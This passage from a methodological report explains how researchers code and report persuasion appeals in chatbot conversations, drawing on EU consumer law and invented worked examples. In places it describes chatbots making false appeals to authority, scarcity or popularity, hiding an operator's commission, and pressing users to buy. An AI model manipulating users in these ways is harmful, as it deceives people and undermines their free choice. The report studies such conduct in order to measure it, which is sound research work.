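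One user was "not as quick to trust official government sources" as the chatbot seemed to be. Another thought it accepted anything "written out or told to you as the truth". Wardle and colleagues call this kind of reaction negative anthropomorphism, in which users attribute human faults such as gullibility to the chatbot and dismiss its arguments for that reason. Some users argued that liberals program all AI chatbots.

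A coder would mark an appeal to a government report as authority in all of these conversations. The report supports the chatbot's case for a user who trusts the government, but a user who suspects a cover-up may take it as a sign that the chatbot has been fooled. Suppose the appeal makes 60% of users 10 percentage points more likely to agree and the other 40% 15 points less likely. The average effect would be zero, even though the appeal affected every user. Opposing effects like these could also explain a weak result such as the one for social proof in the book study.

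The quotations come from people who resisted, so they show how an appeal can fail but not how often it does. Wardle and colleagues recommend asking people how they see the chatbot before and during the conversation. Researchers could then check whether an appeal to authority works differently on people who see the chatbot as an expert than on people who see it as a mouthpiece.

They also found that DebunkBot often used techniques from motivational interviewing, a counselling method that relies on open questions, affirmation and repeating back what the person has said, even though its instructions hadn't mentioned the method. A researcher testing one principle therefore can't assume that a chatbot will use no other techniques.

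### The missing comparison

None of these experiments added or removed a single principle while keeping the rest of the conversation the same. The instructions for Google DeepMind's cues group covered several cues, and Sabour's tactics agent had a list of tactics. The book study changed both the chatbot's goal and how openly it pursued that goal. These designs can show that instructions change people's choices, but not how much of the change came from a particular principle, such as social proof or scarcity. The student collecting for charity in Cialdini's example was closer to a proper test because she changed one line of her request.

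A chatbot experiment could likewise give every reader the same book recommendation and randomly add either a true sentence such as "Most people who liked your last book finished this one too" or a neutral sentence of the same length. Any difference in choices beyond what chance would produce would be the effect of that appeal on those readers.

Such experiments need many people. A common rule of thumb for the number in each group is

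$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

where $p$ is the share who would choose the book anyway and $d$ is the smallest difference worth detecting. If $p$ is 50% and $d$ is 5 percentage points, each group needs about 1,600 people. Testing the seven principles separately against one control group would take 12,800, more than Google DeepMind recruited. If chance instead decided independently whether each of the seven appeals appeared in a given conversation, about 3,200 people would be enough, provided the appeals don't strongly alter each other's effects.

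The researchers would have to insert the sentences themselves or check every conversation, because telling a model to use a principle doesn't guarantee that it will. The agents in *Belief Cascades* planned to use social proof far more often than they actually used it. Coders would still have to confirm that each appeal appeared where it was randomly assigned and that the chatbot had not added others.

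## How coders can treat an honest appeal

A bookshop's chatbot that truthfully writes "Most people who liked your last book finished this one too" is making an honest appeal to social proof. Under a neutral codebook, the message gets the same label as it would if the chatbot had made those readers up. Researchers can handle honest appeals in at least five ways, and their choice can change a published rate by a factor of several even when the coders make no mistakes.

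Take an invented example. Coders read 1,000 replies from a health chatbot and find an appeal to authority in 400 of them, one per reply. They then look up the facts:

- 200 appeals are accurate and relevant, such as "Most knee surgeons would try physiotherapy first" when a survey of surgeons confirms it.
- 40 are true but irrelevant. A famous physicist really does take the vitamin, for instance, but knows nothing special about vitamins.
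- 60 are false.
- 100 are impossible to check, often because the reply names nobody ("Experts agree").

| Rule | Replies counted | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count every appeal | 400 | 40% |
| Exclude appeals verified as accurate and relevant | 40 + 60 + 100 = 200 | 20% |
| Count only false appeals | 60 to 160 | 6% to 16% |
| Code the principle and rate manipulativeness separately | 400, plus a rating for all 1,000 | 40%, plus the share rated manipulative |
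| Add codes for truth, relevance, interest and freedom to refuse | 400, with a breakdown | 40%, of which 20 points are verified as accurate and relevant |

### What each rule measures

Counting every appeal measures how often a chatbot uses a principle. Coders need only the conversation and the codebook, so most published counts use this rule, including those in *Mind What You Ask For*. It is also the only one of the five rules that works when nobody can check the facts. But the resulting rate doesn't show whether the appeals are honest. If the operator replaced all 60 false appeals with accurate ones, the rate would still be 40%.

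Excluding accurate and relevant evidence stops good advice from counting against a chatbot, but the coder has to know whether each claim is true and relevant to the user's decision. The appeals still counted include both bad ones and ones that nobody managed to confirm, so the rate partly depends on how thoroughly the coders checked. If they find sources for the 100 unchecked appeals a month later and 80 prove accurate and relevant, the rate falls from 20% to 12% even though the chatbot's replies haven't changed.

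This rule also distorts comparisons between principles. A coder can look up a named medical trial in minutes, but may never find out how many rooms a hotel had free last March. Scarcity appeals could look less honest than authority appeals only because their facts are harder to check. The rule also excludes every accurate appeal, including one that the chatbot repeats five times to a user who has already said no.

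Counting only false or pressing appeals comes closest to measuring wrongdoing. The coder needs the facts as well as a definition of pressure. With falsehood alone, the 60 confirmed cases set the minimum and the unchecked ones set the maximum:

$$\frac{60}{1000} \le \text{rate of false appeals} \le \frac{60 + 100}{1000}$$

If the chatbot also presses the user in 30 of the 240 true appeals, and in none of the unchecked ones, the range becomes 9% to 19%.

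Researchers should publish the range rather than a single estimate. A fifth of the 300 checked appeals were false, and assuming the same rate among the other 100 gives an estimate of 8%. But the unchecked appeals probably don't resemble the checked ones. A chatbot that invents a consensus has no real source to name, so false appeals may be especially common among the vague ones.

This rule also leaves out the physicist's appeal about vitamins, because it is true and may involve no pressure. It leaves out a true recommendation from an adviser that hides its commission, too.

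Coders can record which principle a reply uses and separately rate how manipulative the reply is, as *ChatbotManip* did with its general rating. This separates description from judgement and lets researchers test whether a principle is a warning sign of manipulation, by comparing the ratings of replies with and without its code.

Raters need an agreed definition of manipulation and the facts behind each appeal. Someone who has just marked a reply "authority" may be more likely to call it manipulative, so one group should code the principles and another should judge manipulation.

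The most informative rule keeps the neutral code and adds four more for each appeal.

| Code | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Is the factual content true? | True, false, could not check, no factual claim |
| Relevance | Would the fact matter to someone choosing carefully? | Yes, no, unclear |
| Disclosed interest | Could the user tell who gains from a yes? | Yes, no, nobody gains, unknown |
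| Freedom to refuse | Did the chatbot leave refusal easy? | Yes, no |

The line "We have four left in your size", from the mattress conversation, shows how these work. Whether it is true depends on the shop's stock. The number is relevant to how long the customer can wait but not to whether the mattress suits her back, so the coder should note which decision it bears on. It is obvious that a mattress shop's chatbot wants to sell mattresses. The customer is free to refuse, because the chatbot accepts that she wants to think about it. The coder can note that the only open question is whether the stock claim is true.

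The extra codes add a lot of work. For one principle, each coder has to make four judgements on each of 400 appeals, or 1,600 decisions. Each code also needs its own agreement figure, and some combinations of codes will be too rare to analyse. Researchers should not combine the answers into a single honesty score, because a polite tone would then make up for a false claim.

### Records that settle what a transcript leaves open

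A transcript usually omits the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), the operator's financial interest, the actual stock level and the contents of any source the chatbot cited. Other records can supply most of this information.

| Missing evidence | Record to ask for | Doubt that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The full instructions in force at the time, with any documents or data that the software gave the model | Training may have shaped the reply as well |
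| Operator's interest | Commission contracts, lists of paid placements and results of tests on wording | A contract identifies who gained, but not why the model wrote the sentence |
| Stock level | The inventory log for that product and size at the minute of the message | "Left" may ignore a delivery due tomorrow |
| Cited source | A copy of the source as it stood on that date | The chatbot may have summarised it unfairly |

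Before marking a cited claim true, the coder should confirm that the source exists and read the relevant passage. A chatbot may cite a real trial that found something else or tested a different group of patients.

Coders can judge some claims only with records from after the conversation. UK government guidance gives the example of a shop that takes 50% off a product from 1 to 7 May, then 50% off everything, including that product, from 8 to 14 May. The first offer did end on 7 May, but the guidance treats the deadline as misleading because buyers had no real need to hurry. A coder who had only the first week's price list would have marked the claim true and relevant.

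Another example is a checkout timer that restarts when it runs out or when the customer refreshes the page. Anyone can expose the false deadline by waiting a few minutes. A researcher with access to a live chatbot can check its deadlines the same way, for example by asking on Monday for a price that supposedly expired on Sunday.

The records can also bias the coding. A coder who has read "close the sale at any cost" in a system prompt may find pressure in an innocent sentence. Coders should therefore mark the principle and the freedom to refuse from the conversation alone, then open the records to judge truth and interest. If no records exist, they should answer "could not check".

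### Truth conditions in European consumer law

Coders can take part of their codebook from consumer law, because regulators have had to decide which sales claims are wrong. Annex I of the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive*, adopted in 2005 and amended since, lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. Three sets of its entries match scarcity, authority and social proof fairly closely.

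| Principle | Entry in Annex I | Covered, if false | Not clearly covered, even if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Point 7: falsely stating that a product, or particular terms, will be available only for a very limited time, to force a quick decision | "This price ends tonight." | "We have four left in your size." |
| Authority | Point 4: claiming that a public or private body has approved, endorsed or authorised a product or trader when it hasn't | "The national physiotherapy association endorses Model A." | "Physiotherapists recommend Model A." |
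| Social proof | Points 23b and 23c: presenting reviews as coming from real customers without reasonable checks; submitting or commissioning false reviews, or misrepresenting real ones | "Verified buyers say it cured their back pain." | "Most side sleepers choose Model A." |

Unlike the neutral codes, all three entries specify when an appeal is wrong. None of them prohibits the principle itself, so they don't cover a true deadline, a real endorsement, or genuine reviews that the trader has checked.

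It is surprising that neither point 7 nor point 18 covers every false stock count, since "only four left" is a familiar sales line. Point 7 deals with time, and point 18 covers inaccurate information about the chance of finding a product only if the trader means to get the consumer to buy on worse terms than the market normally offers. A false stock count at an ordinary price would instead come under the general rule in Article 6, which bars traders from misleading people about availability, among other things, if the claim is likely to change an average consumer's decision.

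The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November, would replace the Directive and carry over the practices in Annex I. Its ban on manipulative design would cover false claims that a product is almost sold out, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states still have to discuss the proposal.

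The other two gaps are less familiar. Point 4 concerns approval by a body, and "physiotherapists" are a profession rather than a body. An invented recommendation might still break Article 6, which covers statements about direct or indirect approval of a product. The popularity claim is harder to place because Article 6 lists the subjects a misleading claim has to be about, including price, benefits and the trader's qualifications, but not the number of buyers. A lawyer would have to argue that popularity implies something about one of the listed subjects. A codebook can avoid the problem by marking any false claim about other people's choices.

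Annex I is less useful for the remaining principles. Point 20 prohibits calling something free if the consumer has to pay for it, which would cover a false gift offered before a request. Point 22 prohibits a trader from posing as a consumer, so it may well apply to a shop's chatbot that writes "I bought one myself". No entry covers insincere praise or a shop that treats a casual remark as a promise.

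#### Claims that nobody can prove

Under Article 12 of the Directive, a court or authority can ask a trader for evidence of a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or too weak. If coders applied this rule to the 1,000 replies, they could end up counting all 100 unchecked appeals as false, which would give a rate of 16%.

That makes sense in a legal case, where the trader has the records and a chance to produce them. Researchers with old transcripts may have nobody to ask. They can borrow part of the idea by adding "unsubstantiated" to the truth code for claims that the operator failed to support when asked. "Could not check" would then cover claims that nobody had the chance to support, and neither group would be coded as "false".

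Point 23b instead depends on whether the trader took reasonable steps to check that the reviewers were customers, so a coder can examine a shop's checking procedure without tracing the reviewers. *Directive (EU) 2024/825 on empowering consumers for the green transition* (2024) likewise adds to Annex I generic environmental claims that the trader does not properly substantiate. A chatbot that calls a mattress "eco-friendly" without evidence could break this rule even if nobody proves the claim wrong.

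Even regulators leave many cases unresolved. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU warns firms over misleading online consumer reviews* reports that national authorities screened 223 major websites for misleading reviews and, on 144 of them, couldn't confirm that the traders were doing enough to ensure the reviewers were real customers. According to Wired-Gov's *Protecting consumers from misleading reviews*, the authorities concluded that at least 55% of the sites potentially broke the law and had doubts about another 18%. The word "potentially" matters because these violations were unconfirmed, and researchers should likewise keep unchecked appeals separate from false ones.

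#### True claims that still break the rules

A codebook based on the Directive would need more than a truth code. Article 6 covers claims that are factually correct but presented deceptively. Article 7 covers traders who hide their commercial purpose, and point 11a covers search results that don't disclose paid placement. These are good models for the disclosed-interest code, although lawyers could argue about whether a single chatbot recommendation is a "search result".

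Articles 8 and 9, which deal with pressure, direct authorities to consider persistence, threatening language and whether a trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair someone's judgement. Point 30 goes further and prohibits telling consumers that the trader's job is at risk if they don't buy, with no exception for traders whose jobs really are at risk. The law rejects this appeal for the pressure it applies, even when it is true, so it would fit the freedom-to-refuse code.

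To breach point 7, the trader must also make the false claim in order to force an immediate decision. For research, it is simpler to leave out this condition and record only whether the time limit was false. The resulting code is broader than point 7, so a positive label wouldn't establish a breach.

The Directive covers only dealings between businesses and consumers, so it doesn't apply to the chatbots that argued about the death penalty in *Mind What You Ask For*, or to those that advised people about changing religion. Researchers can still use its truth conditions for those conversations, but they shouldn't describe a false appeal to scripture as an unfair commercial practice.

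Some of the legal categories are also too broad for coding by principle. In a letter to online businesses, the UK government uses "urgency claim" to cover scarcity, popularity, "act fast" and time-limited claims. That suits a regulator worried about hurried purchases, but a coder who adopted the term could not distinguish scarcity from social proof.

### Wording for reports

"The chatbot used authority in 40% of replies" is accurate under a neutral codebook but easy to misread. "Used" suggests a deliberate tactic, and "authority" can sound like an exercise of power. A reader who knows Cialdini from sales training may think the chatbot manipulated people in 40% of its replies, a misreading that a few more words would prevent.

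| Instead of | Write |
|---|---|
| "The chatbot used authority in 40% of replies." | "In 400 of 1,000 replies, the chatbot gave the backing of an expert or institution as a reason to accept its advice. This count includes accurate and relevant appeals." |
| "A fifth of replies misused authority." | "In 200 of 1,000 replies, coders did not confirm the appeal to authority as accurate and relevant. They found 60 appeals false and 40 irrelevant, and could not check 100." |
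| "The chatbot lied about experts in up to 16% of replies." | "Between 6% and 16% of replies contained a false appeal to authority. The range reflects 100 appeals that coders could not check." |

The second problem with "lied" in the last row is that it implies an intention to deceive. "False" describes the claim and leaves the cause open. "Exploited", "deployed" and "weaponised" also imply a purpose, so researchers should keep them for cases where a system prompt or other record gives evidence of one.

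Coders also need to state the denominator. The 60 false appeals are 6% of all replies but 15% of the appeals to authority, and a critic and a company could each quote the figure that suits them. *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics* (Kitson, 2026) reports the European Commission's finding that more than 80% of popular shopping sites and apps contained manipulative marketing tactics, which is a share of sites and apps rather than of replies.

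Charts need the same care, because people copy them without the surrounding text. A chart of neutral codes can safely be titled "Replies containing each type of appeal" but not "Manipulation by type." If the researchers checked the facts, they can divide each bar into appeals that were true and relevant, true but irrelevant, false, or unchecked. If they didn't, a note under the chart should read "Coders did not check whether these appeals were true."

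That line belongs in the abstract too, since many readers will read only the abstract. For the invented study, it could read: "The chatbot appealed to authority in 40% of replies. Half of these appeals were accurate and relevant, 10% were true but irrelevant, 15% were false, and we could not check the remaining 25%."
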